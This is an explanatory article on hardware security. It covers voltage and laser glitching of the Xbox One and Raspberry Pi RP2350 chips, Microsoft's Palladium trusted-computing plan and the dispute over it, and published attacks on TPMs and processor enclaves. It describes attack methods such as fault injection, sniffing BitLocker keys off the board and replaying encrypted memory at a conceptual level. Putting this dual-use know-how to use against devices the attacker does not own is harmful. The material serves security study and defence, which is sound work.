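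Finding the right moments took most of the effort. Unlike the Xbox 360, the Xbox One did not report its progress, and Gaasedelen could not watch the ROM run, so he had to infer what it was doing from changes in power use, activity on the chip's pins and when it read its fuses. He built his own instruments to do this.

To use Bliss, an owner has to open the console and modify the board. KitGuru stressed that no simple software version exists. TechSpot mentioned speculation that someone might build a modchip to automate the glitches. By 2026 the practical threat to Microsoft was small, since newer models had largely replaced the console. Commenters on Hacker News thought the console's official developer mode and the availability of its games on PCs had long reduced demand for a hack.

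Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or One X, according to Particle.news' *Voltage-Glitch Hack Cracks the Original 2013 Xbox One's Boot ROM*. A Hacker News commenter on the talk wrote that the first chips contained some anti-glitch circuits that Microsoft had not finished debugging and switched on in later production runs. This second-hand account fits *Hardening with Hardware*, a 2018 presentation in which Microsoft's David Weston listed glitch protection among the security features of the Xbox One X. If the account is right, Bliss defeated the random pauses and repeated checks in the ROM, but not the full set of defences that Microsoft had designed.

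### The odds of two faults

Each of Gaasedelen's glitches worked about 1% of the time, even with good settings. If the two are independent, the chance that both work in the same start-up is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. An attacker can keep restarting the console, so the useful figure is the chance *P* of at least one success in *n* tries:

*P* = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*

Setting *P* to 0.95 and solving for *n* gives

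*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

A machine can do the restarting. The table assumes one try per second.

| Tries | Chance of at least one success | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 17 minutes |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.8 hours |
| 30,000 | 95% | 8.3 hours |
| 46,000 | 99% | 12.8 hours |

An attack that succeeds once in 10,000 tries will therefore probably work overnight, once the attacker has found good settings. Gaasedelen's search for those settings took up to millions of runs, and a million runs at one per second take almost 12 days. He had to do the search only once for the model, but the overnight wait applies to each console.

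Two faults can also be much harder to find than one, depending on what the attacker can observe. Suppose each glitch could fall at any of 1,000 moments. If the attacker can tell when the first glitch has worked, he can search for the two moments separately and try up to 2,000 settings. If he learns nothing until both have worked, he may have to try a million combinations, each of them many times. This is why hiding the ROM's progress was valuable, and why Gaasedelen put so much work into measuring it from outside.

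### A prize for breaking a $1 chip

Console makers rarely invite people to attack their chips. In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, the British maker of small computers, invited attacks on its new RP2350, a processor that costs about a dollar and is designed to be built into other products. The company hid a 128-bit secret in the chip's fuse memory, locked the chip as a customer would, and offered $10,000 to the first person to read it within a month. Nobody did, so the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year.

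The RP2350 had fault defences that the Xbox 360's early processors lacked. Four built-in detectors reset the chip if they picked up a voltage glitch. A separate circuit, the redundancy coprocessor, added random delays, checked important values twice and confirmed that the program's steps had run in the right order.

Four entries succeeded, and Raspberry Pi paid the full $20,000 for each. Hextree, a security company Raspberry Pi had hired to evaluate the chip, found a fifth attack. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) described all five in *Security through Transparency* at WOOT, a workshop on attack techniques. The last column of the table refers to the A4, a corrected version of the chip that Raspberry Pi released in July 2025.

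| Attacker | What the attack did | How it got past the defences | Equipment | Fixed in the A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cullen | made the chip start with the wrong security settings | the settings memory repeated an old value when its power failed | voltage glitching, on a modified chip | yes |
| Muench | skipped an instruction, so the chip restarted into unsigned code | the detectors expected a faster clock | voltage glitching | yes |
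| Courdesses | made the chip check one program and run another | the laser did not disturb the detectors | laser, on an opened chip | yes |
| Hextree | skipped two instructions, so secret data stayed readable | the pulse affected only part of the chip | electromagnetic pulses | yes |
| IOActive | read the fuses from an image | it involved no fault to detect | ion beam | no |

Cullen's attack exploited one of the RP2350's defences. When the chip starts, it reads its security settings from fuse memory. Raspberry Pi knew that an attacker might cut the power to that memory, so it made the chip also read a known "guard" value just before or after each setting. A wrong guard value would reveal a power failure. But without power, the memory kept returning the last value it had read. Cullen cut the power just after a guard reading, so the guard checks passed and the chip took the guard value as its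 settings. That value happened to switch on a pair of processor cores with debugging allowed.

Muench exploited a gap between two carefully written routines. The routine that received a restart command over USB was protected against faults, but it passed the command to another routine that treated it as safe. Skipping either of two instructions there was enough for the attack to succeed. He took several months to find the gap and make the attack work.

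Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* reports that the detectors, at their highest sensitivity, caught many voltage glitches but missed enough for an attack to remain feasible. Hextree also found that an attacker could measure the coprocessor's random delays from outside. Raspberry Pi lowered its estimates of how well its detectors worked, how hard it was to inject several faults, and how much a laser attack cost.

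Laser equipment has become much cheaper. Tom's Hardware priced a commercial laser station at up to $150,000 and a simpler one at about $10,000, and reported that two hackers planned to publish a design for one that costs about $500. Courdesses built his own system on a limited budget. IOActive considered it clear that a focused laser should be able to avoid the chip's detectors, since there are only four.

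Reading the fuses with an ion beam was painstaking and expensive, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, and an attacker would have to repeat it for every chip. So far, IOActive's method could show only whether at least one bit in each neighbouring pair was set.

Raspberry Pi's A4 version of the chip blocked the other four attacks. Three of the fixes were in the boot ROM, so the company had to change the chip's wiring layers and manufacture new chips. It stopped making the old version and withdrew unsold stock, but it had already sold more than half a million Pico 2 family boards containing the chip. Owners of old chips could block Muench's and Hextree's attacks by permanently disabling certain functions, though blocking Hextree's meant they could no longer update the device over USB. They could not block Cullen's or Courdesses's attacks this way.

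### A laser against the corrected chip

*Shoot on (Core)Sight* (Plin, November 2026) reported a successful attack on the A4 with the chip's glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity. The attack re-enabled the chip's debugging functions, which gave access to its memory.

The fuse that disables debugging has eight copies and counts as set if at least three of them are set, so changing a single copy would have no effect. But the chip also has a register that can override the fuse while the chip is running, and it had no comparable protection. Plin used a laser to change two bits in this register.

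Plin first had to find those bits on the chip. Transistors give off a faint infrared glow when they switch, so he photographed the chip through its back while a program kept changing the register. Each of five comparisons took about 11 hours of exposure. Together they narrowed the laser search to 0.006% of the chip's logic area. Once he knew the positions, he could use the laser to restore debugging in as little as five seconds.

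The product's software blocked access to the secret soon after start-up. Plin therefore put the chip into a rescue mode, in which it restarts and waits, then used the laser to switch on debugging and read all 128 bits. The product's software can't fully prevent this attack because it doesn't run in rescue mode.

Plin's equipment cost about $250,000, but he did not test whether a cheaper laser would work, so the A4's improvements may not force attackers to spend that much. He also used only one chip, which he studied with his own software before locking it. A thief with a locked product would have to find the laser positions on a spare chip and then try them on the locked one. The positions would probably match on chips of the same design, but Plin did not test this. He told Raspberry Pi about the attack in July 2026.

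Raspberry Pi's second competition, also launched in July 2025, tested resistance to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from measurements such as a chip's power use. Entrants had to extract the key from the routine that decrypts the chip's software. After almost six months without a winner, the company stopped randomising the order of the routine's memory accesses, which had been one of its defences, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026). *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) describes a successful attack, in which the researchers did much of the work with the AI model Claude. They found that the routine resisted standard attacks well, but thought their method would probably also work with the removed defence restored, given some extra processing. Humans still supplied the direction and the main ideas, but such AI help should reduce the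 need for skilled labour, which is a large part of the cost of these attacks.

### Whether the defences prevent attacks

Random delays slow an attack by a predictable amount. If a check can happen at any of 100 moments and the attacker can't tell which, a glitch that worked 1% of the time will work 0.01% of the time. The attacker then needs about 30,000 tries instead of 300. At one try per second, that takes a night instead of five minutes, which is still practical for an automated attack. If the attacker can measure the delay as it happens, as Hextree did, it doesn't slow the attack.

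Repeated checks are more powerful because the chances of defeating each one multiply together. Requiring a third fault with a 1% success rate would have reduced Bliss's chance of success per attempt from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, and an attacker would have needed about 35 days per console for a 95% chance of success. But this works only if one fault cannot defeat several checks and every route to the secret has them. Plin avoided the eight copies of the fuse by attacking the one register that could override them. He recommended extending the redundancy from the stored setting to the circuit that acts on it.

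Detectors can make the cheapest attacks unreliable, and a filter inside the chip can stop some of them completely, as the last Xbox 360 seems to show. Harrison and colleagues write that hackers widely consider that model secure against physical attacks, and treat the reset glitch as an implementation error that better engineering could prevent. That is reasonable for a specific method such as pulsing the reset line, but less convincing for fault injection in general, because the attacker can cause a different disturbance elsewhere. The lack of a public attack on the last Xbox 360 is also weak evidence that the console is secure, since anyone who wanted a modified console could buy an older one.

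These defences have mostly made attacks more expensive, sometimes much more. That was enough for Microsoft. Nobody published a way to glitch the Xbox One's boot ROM for more than 12 years, and each owner still has to modify the console's hardware to use the glitch. The same defences would be less useful for protecting a secret that an attacker would pay $250,000 to get.

None of these chips imposed a serious penalty for failed attempts. The RP2350 resets when its detectors register a glitch, and the attacker can try again. If a chip instead detected every failed attempt and permanently erased its keys after 100 of them, an attacker with a 1 in 10,000 chance per try would have only a 1% chance of success before the keys were erased. He would need about 300 chips for a 95% chance of breaking one, and if he wanted the secret in a particular chip, the others would be useful only for practice.

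With such a limit, an ordinary fault in the power supply could destroy a customer's device, and an attack that the detectors miss, such as Plin's, would not be counted. The chip must also protect the counter as carefully as the keys. Microsoft's limit of five failed starts on the Xbox 360 was much stricter than 100, but hackers removed it by editing an unsigned program.

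## Palladium: design, opposition and what survived

In June 2002 Microsoft announced a plan, code-named Palladium, to give ordinary PCs a hardware root of trust. It did so even though PC parts come from many companies and PC owners expect to run whatever they like, whereas console makers design the hardware and system software together and buyers take the result as it is. Microsoft renamed the plan the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003, postponed most of it in 2005 and never sold the original design. Nearly every new Windows PC still contains some of its functions.

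Palladium began as an effort to ease Hollywood's fear of digital copying. *The Big Secret* (Levy, 2002), the Newsweek article that revealed the project, traced it to Peter Biddle, who dealt with the DVD industry for Microsoft and began looking for solutions in 1997. He and two Microsoft researchers worked on the problem alongside their regular jobs until the company made it an official project in October 2001.

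Biddle came to think that protecting copyright and protecting privacy were the same technical problem. Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, recorded this in his notes on a Microsoft briefing. Hettinga (2002) forwarded those notes to a mailing list in *Palladium summary?*. A studio that sends a film to a customer and a patient who sends medical records to an insurer both put data on someone else's computer and want to limit what happens to it there. Biddle's group thought software alone could not enforce such limits on a PC.

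### Two systems on one computer

Palladium would have divided a PC into two parts. Windows and its programs would run in one as before, while a small separate kernel called the nexus would run protected programs called agents in the other. *A Trusted Open Platform* (England, Lampson and colleagues, 2003) explains the designers' reasons. A mass-market operating system has tens of millions of lines of code, plus drivers from many companies, and one error anywhere can expose everything. The designers thought it more realistic to move secrets out of Windows' reach than to make all of that code safe.

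The separation required a new processor mode. The nexus could mark areas of memory as trusted, and the processor would allow access to them only in this mode. Neither the Windows kernel nor a device with direct memory access could then read an agent's data. Microsoft also planned encrypted links from the keyboard and mouse to the agents, and from the agents to the screen. Without these, a virus could record a password as the user typed it, or show a false message to trick them into approving a payment.

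Two further features, sealed storage and attestation, depended on a security chip. Microsoft planned to use version 1.2 of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, was then specifying. Microsoft's LaMacchia compared the chip to a smart card soldered to the motherboard in *An Overview of Palladium*. It would hold a secret AES key for encryption and a private RSA key for signatures, both unique to that PC, and would never release either. It would also contain a random number generator, counters and a register for the hash of the running nexus.

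Unlike a console, a Palladium PC would start any operating system and any nexus, including one the owner had written. The hardware would only record which nexus it had started, and the chip would release secrets based on that record. An owner who replaced Microsoft's nexus could not use the new one to read data sealed for the old one.

### A document that opens only on an approved machine

Suppose a company wants a lawyer to read a confidential contract on her PC but not copy it. The company trusts one nexus, whose hash is *N*, and one viewing program, whose hash is *V*. In simplified form, Palladium would have delivered the contract like this:

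1. The lawyer starts the nexus. The hardware calculates its hash, *N*, and stores it in the chip's register, where software cannot alter it. The nexus starts the viewer and calculates its hash, *V*.
2. The company's server sends a random challenge *c*, which prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
3. The viewer creates a temporary pair of keys. The nexus passes *c*, *V* and the temporary public key *P* to the chip, which adds *N* from its register and signs all four values.
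4. The server checks the signature, the manufacturer's certificate for the chip, the challenge and both hashes. If everything is in order, it encrypts the contract so that only the holder of the temporary private key can read it, and sends it.
5. The viewer decrypts the contract in protected memory and displays it over the encrypted link to the screen.

The signed message in step 3 is the attestation. It must include the temporary key, because otherwise another program could pass on the viewer's attestation and substitute its own key.

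The lawyer also wants to read the contract tomorrow without asking the server again. The viewer therefore has to save a secret *s*, the key that opens its stored copy. If it simply wrote *s* to the disk, any program could read it. The nexus instead asks the chip to seal *s*, and the chip returns

*B* = *E*_*K*(*r*, *N*, *s*)

where *E*_*K* is encryption with the chip's own AES key, including a check against tampering, and *r* is a random number. The PC can keep *B* on an ordinary disk. To open it, the chip decrypts *B* and compares the *N* inside with the hash in its register. It releases *s* only if they match. The nexus applies the same test to the viewer, using *V*.

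| What the lawyer tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Copies the saved files to another PC | That PC's chip has a different key and cannot decrypt *B* |
| Starts a nexus altered to allow copying | Its hash is not *N*, so the chip returns an error |
| Alters the viewer | Its hash is not *V*, so the nexus withholds *s* |
| Captures the screen with another program | The protected display prevents it |
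| Photographs the screen | She gets a readable copy |
| Fits memory that an outside circuit can read | She may get the decrypted contract |

The random number *r* protects the lawyer's privacy. If the chip always sealed the same text in the same way, a program could seal an empty text and use the result as a serial number for her PC.

Sealing also makes updates awkward, since changing one bit of the nexus changes *N*. Before the owner switches to a new nexus, the old one must reseal its secrets for it. The old nexus might first check a signed statement that names the new hash. Moving to a new PC raises a similar problem. According to the notes that Hettinga passed on, the program that sealed the data could forbid the move, allow it with the user's password, or require a third party's consent, and the program's author, not the lawyer, would make that choice.

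Microsoft (2003) stated in a technical FAQ that Palladium offered no defence against hardware attacks by the person in control of the machine. It added that extracting a chip's keys would compromise only that PC, whereas the first Xbox's shared key had opened every console.

That is true of sealed data, but it understates the risk to attestation. Someone with one chip's signing key could imitate an approved PC in software and request any document a server would send to such a PC. England and colleagues acknowledged this danger. Others could detect and revoke a published key, but a thief who used the key quietly would be much harder to catch.

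### The dispute over control

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, argued that trusted computing would transfer ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote its software (Anderson 2003, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*). Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement on the principle that users should be able to study and change the programs they run, called it "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US campaign group, feared that Microsoft would become the gatekeeper of identification and authentication (*Microsoft Palladium*).

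Microsoft replied that owners would decide which nexus and which programs to run, and that Palladium could not block ordinary software or delete files. A program might require a licence to run, but that requirement would apply only to that program. Microsoft also promised to publish the nexus source code so that outsiders could check these claims.

Some critics described restrictions that were not in Palladium's published design. Anderson wrote that the nexus would check that hardware was on an approved list and that software components were signed. Stallman warned that some versions of trusted computing would prevent people from installing free operating systems. In *Trusted Computing*, a critical assessment for the EFF, Schoen (2003) wrote that the most common misconception was that the new PCs could not run existing software.

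Microsoft had helped cause the confusion. In an interview published by Microsoft (2002), the project's general manager, John Manferdelli, said that Palladium would greatly reduce the risk of many viruses and that its memory would run only "trusted" code. Levy's article, based on briefings from the team, listed the end of viruses and spam among the benefits. A year later Microsoft blamed media hype for such expectations and said Palladium would not by itself stop viruses or spam.

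The critics had a stronger case when they argued that users could be pressured into attestation, even though Microsoft said it was voluntary. Schoen gave the example of banks whose websites accepted only Microsoft's browser. Customers could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's without the bank detecting it. With attestation this would fail, so they would have to use the approved browser or change banks.

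Anderson applied the same reasoning to Microsoft Office. A law firm switching to a rival product in 2003 had to install it, retrain its staff and convert its files. If a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need each client's permission to move them. Most firms would stay, so Microsoft could charge them more. Microsoft answered that PCs with Palladium would be more open than phones and other closed devices, because anyone could build a protection system on them. That does not answer Anderson's point, because a firm whose documents are already in one company's system gains little from the existence of others.

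Anderson and Stallman also feared censorship. Anderson imagined courts ordering a software company to delete a defamatory paper from every PC, and Stallman imagined a boss sending an improper order that would vanish before the employee could show it to anyone. Microsoft correctly said that Palladium contained no such function. But Schoen pointed out that a word processor could check documents against a downloaded list of banned ones, and that attestation and sealed storage would make it almost impossible for the computer's owner to remove the check.

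Privacy groups also worried about the chip's signing key, which could identify a PC wherever it went. EPIC compared it to the serial number in Intel's Pentium III processors, which had drawn much protest. Microsoft proposed intermediary companies in response. A PC would prove to one of them that it had a genuine chip, and the company would certify a new random key without naming the chip. Users could have as many of these keys as they wanted. Microsoft conceded that the intermediaries could keep records linking the keys to the PC, so users would still have to trust them.

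Schoen accepted that all four features could improve security and proposed one change, which he called Owner Override. It would let an owner who was physically present order the chip to sign a false report about the PC's software. A virus could not give that order, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner had not made. An employer that owned its staff's PCs would keep control of them.

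In the earlier example, the lawyer could use Owner Override to run an altered viewer and have the chip report *V*. The company could then no longer rely on the report and would have to trust the lawyer herself. Schoen admitted that his proposal had this drawback, and that it would also prevent online games from using attestation against cheating. The Trusted Computing Group did not adopt it. Better engineering could not have settled this disagreement, because someone who distrusts the owner has no reason to believe a report that the owner can falsify.

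### The darknet paper

Members of the Palladium team were themselves sceptical about protecting films and music. In a 2002 paper, Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used the word "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

- some users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form they can copy
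- people will copy works if they can and if the works interest them
- fast connections link these people

It follows that a protection system need fail only once. Suppose a studio sells a film to 10 million people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of extracting an unprotected copy. The chance that nobody succeeds is

(1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ *e*^−10 ≈ 0.00005

or about 1 in 22,000. After the first success, other people need only the copy, not the skill to make one. Separate keys in each PC would prevent a class break of the hardware but would not help the studio, because the extracted film plays anywhere.

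"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" argued that vendors could even lose sales by strengthening protection. A buyer can do less with a protected song than with a free copy, so a shop competing with the darknet would probably earn more from unprotected songs. The paper recommended competing on convenience and price.

Biddle and colleagues' conclusion depended on how quickly copies spread. They observed that lawsuits had closed Napster, which relied on a central index. If people could share only within isolated groups, even weak protection would work well. But they expected groups to overlap, since students, for instance, would carry popular works between friends at university and family at home.

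Some of Palladium's designers also dismissed a proposed remedy, in which music players would look for a hidden mark in each song and refuse to play unlicensed copies. They argued that every detector would need a secret key, that the key would leak, and that buyers would prefer players without detectors. Anderson's account of music censorship relied on such marks, so these designers doubted that the censorship was feasible. His example of a company deleting documents in its own protected format does not depend on the marks.

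Biddle and colleagues limited their argument to the mass market and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. The contract in the earlier example has one recipient instead of 10 million, so the sender can choose her carefully and sue her if it leaks. However, a recipient who badly wants to copy it is far more likely to succeed than an average film buyer. The paper therefore undermined the project's original purpose but not its use for business documents. Bill Gates had already told Levy that Microsoft started with music and then found e-mail and documents "far more interesting".

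### The retreat of 2004 and 2005

Palladium could succeed only if many companies adopted it. A Microsoft vice president told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million units before Palladium made a difference. PC makers would need new processors, chipsets, graphics hardware and USB components, as well as the security chip. In June, Directions on Microsoft's *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2003) warned that hardware makers might balk because customer demand was uncertain. By November, Network Computing's *Security Watch* (2003) considered full deployment unrealistic.

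In May 2004 the press disagreed about whether the project still existed. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves security project NGSCB*, citing a trade newspaper, reported that Microsoft had dropped it because partners would not rewrite their programs. Microsoft spent much of a day at its hardware conference in Seattle denying this, and product manager Mario Juarez said the project was "alive and kicking", according to eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004).

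Juarez told both publications that Microsoft was rethinking the design, so their accounts differ less than their headlines. Only programs written for the nexus could have used the original version, and some software makers objected to the work this required. They asked for a version that would help existing programs. In *Microsoft Modifying Palladium*, Juarez admitted to Fisher (2004), "We set a pretty high bar for entry." In *NGSCB*, the analyst Cherry (2004) wrote that Microsoft had never fully developed the technology and advised customers to leave it out of their plans. Microsoft had evidently abandoned the original design but kept the project's name and aims.

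Microsoft promised more information by the end of 2004 but did not provide it. In 2005 company officials confirmed to IT World Canada that they had postponed most of the plan. The next Windows would support TPMs and include "secure startup" to protect the data on lost laptops. A Microsoft manager called this the "first manifestation" of the larger plan and said that the rest might follow over time.

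### Three explanations

Technical difficulty explains Palladium's delays better than it explains why Microsoft abandoned the project. A Gartner analyst told Levy that Palladium was among the most technically complex things anyone had tried on the PC, and in 2004 Juarez admitted that the team had no plan yet for programs written in Microsoft's newer languages. But Intel and AMD were already working on the necessary processor changes, and nobody at Microsoft mentioned a fundamental obstacle.

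Lack of demand is the explanation with the best evidence. Software makers would have had to rewrite programs for PCs that nobody owned, and PC makers would have had to add parts that no program used. Customers told Microsoft that they liked the aim but wanted it to take less work. Processors had by then gained a simpler protection called No Execute, which stops them from running data as code. Juarez denied a direct connection but said that Microsoft had not foreseen such advances. These advances must have made a costly redesign harder to justify.

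The effect of public opposition is harder to judge. Juarez said in 2002 that responses were very positive overall, according to Computerworld's *One month later, Microsoft offers Palladium details*, but he had an obvious reason to say so. Anderson thought that an earlier protest, over the Pentium III serial number, had made Intel pause a previous version of trusted computing. Opposition may have made customers and software makers less willing to invest in Palladium, but the reasons they gave Microsoft in 2004 were about compatibility and the work involved.

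Microsoft withdrew Palladium before selling it, so attackers never had a product to test. Paul England, one of its designers, expected the first version to contain bugs. Palladium's withdrawal is evidence about how hard it is to get an industry to adopt such hardware, but not about how well the hardware would have resisted attack. Microsoft had not needed anyone's agreement on the Xbox because it specified the whole machine.

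### What lived on in Windows

Secure startup became BitLocker, the disk encryption that Microsoft introduced with Windows Vista in 2007. BitLocker normally uses the TPM to seal the disk's encryption key. If a thief moves the disk to another PC, or starts a different operating system to read it, the TPM does not release the key. The owner can still unlock the disk with a recovery key stored elsewhere.

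The TPM recognises a changed start-up through a process called measured boot. Each program calculates the hash *h* of the next one and sends it to the TPM before starting it. The TPM does not simply store *h*. It updates a register *R* by calculating

*R*_new = *H*(*R*_old, *h*)

where *H* is a hash function. Suppose the register starts at 0, the first program has the hash *a* and the second has *b*. The register then ends at *H*(*H*(0, *a*), *b*). A malicious program that runs later can add further hashes but cannot restore the value that an unaltered start-up would have produced.

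Attestation under Palladium would have needed only the hash of the nexus, which started separately from the PC's firmware. Measured boot includes firmware and loaders from many manufacturers in many versions, so a remote server may have to recognise a very large number of legitimate values. That makes attestation less convenient for a film company than for an employer whose PCs are all alike. Stallman wrote in 2015 that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a platform for copy protection and that the versions then in PCs were not dangerous.

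Secure Boot, which Microsoft brought to Windows PCs with Windows 8 in 2012, blocks unapproved software, whereas measured boot only records what starts. It uses a chain of trust like the Xbox's, in which the firmware starts only loaders whose signatures it can verify. PC makers install Microsoft's public keys, and many versions of Linux start with a small loader that Microsoft has signed. This gives Microsoft some of the gatekeeping power its critics feared. On most PCs the owner can switch Secure Boot off or install other keys, but Microsoft did not allow this on its Windows RT tablets of 2012.

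The separate kernel also returned in 2015, when Windows 10 gained an isolated kernel that uses the processor's virtualisation functions to protect login secrets from the rest of Windows. Users could benefit without rewritten applications, which removed the main complaint of 2004.

Microsoft eventually got a large base of suitable hardware by making such hardware a condition of using Windows. Windows 11, released in 2021, officially requires TPM 2.0 and firmware capable of Secure Boot. By then many processors could provide a TPM in firmware, so PC makers did not need to add a chip.

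Control of these functions now depends on who owns the PC and who asks for its reports:

| Function | Who usually controls it | Main adversary |
|---|---|---|
| BitLocker | the owner, or the employer on a work PC | a thief who has the PC |
| Secure Boot | the PC maker and Microsoft, though most owners can change it | malicious software that starts before Windows |
| Attestation to an employer | the employer | malware, or staff who alter a work PC |
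| Attestation to an outside service | the service, which sets the conditions for access | malware, and sometimes the PC's owner |

Outside services have begun to use this power over owners. By 2022 Stallman had reversed his judgement of the TPM because version 2.0 properly supported remote attestation. His examples came from phones, where Google's Play Integrity service reports whether a phone runs an official version of Android. Some banking apps rely on it and don't run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, much as Schoen had predicted for banks and browsers. On PCs, the online game Valorant has required TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot on Windows 11 since 2021 to hinder cheats. Cheating players have physical access to their own TPMs, a situation that Microsoft had excluded from Palladium's defences in 2003.

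## How trusted computing hardware fared under attack

Palladium never reached customers, but the TPM did. Robertson (2010), in *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, cited an estimate that as many as 100 million PCs and servers contained one. Intel began selling processors with protected areas for secret code and data in 2015, and AMD followed soon afterwards. These areas were similar to those planned for Palladium. Researchers have repeatedly broken both kinds of hardware, with attacks ranging from months of laboratory work to the use of a circuit board that cost less than a console game.

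### Attacks on TPMs

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist, showed how he had physically broken into a flagship TPM from Infineon, the top maker of such chips according to CBS News. He dissolved the package with acid and used tiny needles to pick up the chip's instructions. Secure chips often have a mesh of fine wires over their circuits to keep needles out, and *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) describes a method in which checking for a mesh is an early step. The work took six months and a microscope that sold for around $70,000, according to LinuxSecurity.

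Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible, but that independent tests had found it too difficult to affect many users, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Hardware TPM Hacked*. Tarnovsky said his technique would work on the whole chip family. Both claims may be true, because an attacker can reuse what he learned from one chip but must still work through the next one with acid and needles.

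A laptop thief can usually get in more easily by intercepting the disk key. By default, BitLocker's TPM releases this key during a normal start-up. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key then crosses the circuit board unencrypted, as the first Xbox's key did. Denis Andzakovic of the company Pulse Security read BitLocker keys off the board in 2019, and in 2024 a hacker known as stacksmashing did it on an old Lenovo laptop in under a minute. A start-up PIN prevents this, because the TPM does not release the key until someone enters the PIN.

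In many newer PCs, the TPM is a program running inside the processor, so there are no such wires to tap. *faulTPM* (2023) describes an attack on AMD's version that glitches the supply voltage of AMD's security processor to extract a secret unique to that chip. The attacker can then decrypt everything the TPM has stored in the PC's flash memory, including PIN-protected keys. A TPM normally blocks repeated wrong guesses, but an attacker with a copy of its data can guess on another computer, where that limit doesn't apply. At 1,000 guesses a second, trying every six-digit PIN would take under 17 minutes, though a long passphrase would still help.

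ROCA, a flaw that Matúš Nemec and colleagues published in 2017, did not require the chip at all. An RSA key starts with two secret random primes, which a small chip finds slowly. Infineon's software saved time by considering only numbers of the form

*p* = *k*·*M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*)

where *M* is the product of the smallest primes (2·3·5·7 and so on) and *k* and *a* are random. No such number is divisible by a small prime, so the chip wastes fewer tests. But far fewer numbers have this form. With *M* = 210, an ordinary large prime can leave any of 48 remainders after division by *M*, while one of Infineon's can leave only 12. For 2,048-bit keys, *M* took up about 971 of each prime's 1,024 bits, which left only about 53 for *k*.

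An attacker could guess part of the remainder and calculate the rest of the prime with a method Don Coppersmith published in 1996. The attacker could also tell in advance which keys were weak. The public number *n* is the product of the two primes, so its remainder is also a power of 65537, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Estonia had to replace the keys on about 750,000 identity cards.

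TPM-Fail, published by Daniel Moghimi and colleagues in 2019, described an attack on ECDSA nonces, which had also been the weak point when Sony's keys were exposed. Intel's firmware TPM and a chip from STMicroelectronics signed slightly faster when the nonce began with zeros. By timing many signatures, the researchers learned enough about the nonces to calculate the private key, in one case over a network.

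| Attack | Target | Access | Cost | What the attacker gets | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky | Infineon TPM | the opened chip | $70,000 microscope, six months | the chip's program and secrets | a new chip design |
| Reading the board | BitLocker with a separate TPM | an opened laptop | under $10 by 2024 | the disk key | a start-up PIN |
| ROCA | RSA keys made by Infineon chips | the public key | up to about $40,000 of computing per 2,048-bit key | the private key | an update and new keys |
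| TPM-Fail | Intel firmware TPM, STMicroelectronics chip | software on the PC, or a network | no special equipment | an ECDSA private key | updated firmware or a new chip |
| faulTPM | AMD firmware TPM | a few hours with the PC | about $200 | everything the TPM stores | none for existing chips |

### Secrets inside the processor

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. Intel's SGX, introduced in 2015, protects part of a single program. Two later systems, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so a customer can rent a server without letting the cloud provider read its memory. The industry calls this confidential computing.

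The early attacks used only software. Foreshadow, published in 2018, exploited the way processors start running instructions before checking whether the program is allowed to run them. The processor later discards the results but leaves traces, which the researchers used to recover SGX's secrets, including the keys that signed its attestations. Intel updated the processors' internal instructions, called microcode, and issued new keys.

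Fixes for SGX flaws were slow to reach users. *SGX.Fail* (2022), by Stephan van Schaik and colleagues, examined services that kept accepting machines with known vulnerabilities because rejecting them would have cut off customers still waiting for updates. The team extracted keys from PowerDVD, a program that used SGX to protect Ultra HD Blu-ray films on viewers' PCs. It also obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain meant to keep transactions private.

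### Encryption without freshness

A processor's memory sits on separate modules, and anyone who opens the server can reach the wires between them. TEEs therefore encrypt what they send to memory. Server processors use a method that, slightly simplified, computes

*C* = *E*_*K*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*

where *P* is the data, *K* is the key and *T* is a number derived from the memory address. The same data at different addresses produces different ciphertext. But the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext, as long as the key stays the same.

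Suppose a program writes 0, then 1, then 0 to the same address, and the bus carries the encrypted values 7C, E5 and 7C. An attacker watching the bus learns that the first and third values are equal. If he replaces E5 with 7C after the program writes 1, the processor decrypts it to 0 and continues, because it does not check the data's freshness, meaning whether it is the latest version.

SGX on PCs kept a counter for each block of memory, used it in the encryption, and protected the counters with a tree of checks whose top stayed inside the processor. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) write in *TEE.fail* that Intel gave this up to raise the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. If memory comes in 64-byte blocks and each node in the tree covers eight below it, 512 MB needs 8 levels and 1 TB needs 12. In the worst case, the processor checks every level each time it reads memory. Eight-byte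 counters alone would take up 128 GB of the terabyte.

Intel's engineers knew that the change removed some protections, and discussed it in a 2021 white paper, reissued as *Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (2025). Its table of attacks that the old design stopped includes replaying old memory contents and preventing writes from taking effect. The paper treats these as software attacks, which Intel could block by other means. *SecScale* (2024), an academic paper, also noted the loss of freshness but stated that the new encryption still prevented several attacks that probe the memory bus. In 2025, researchers obtained keys by probing that bus.

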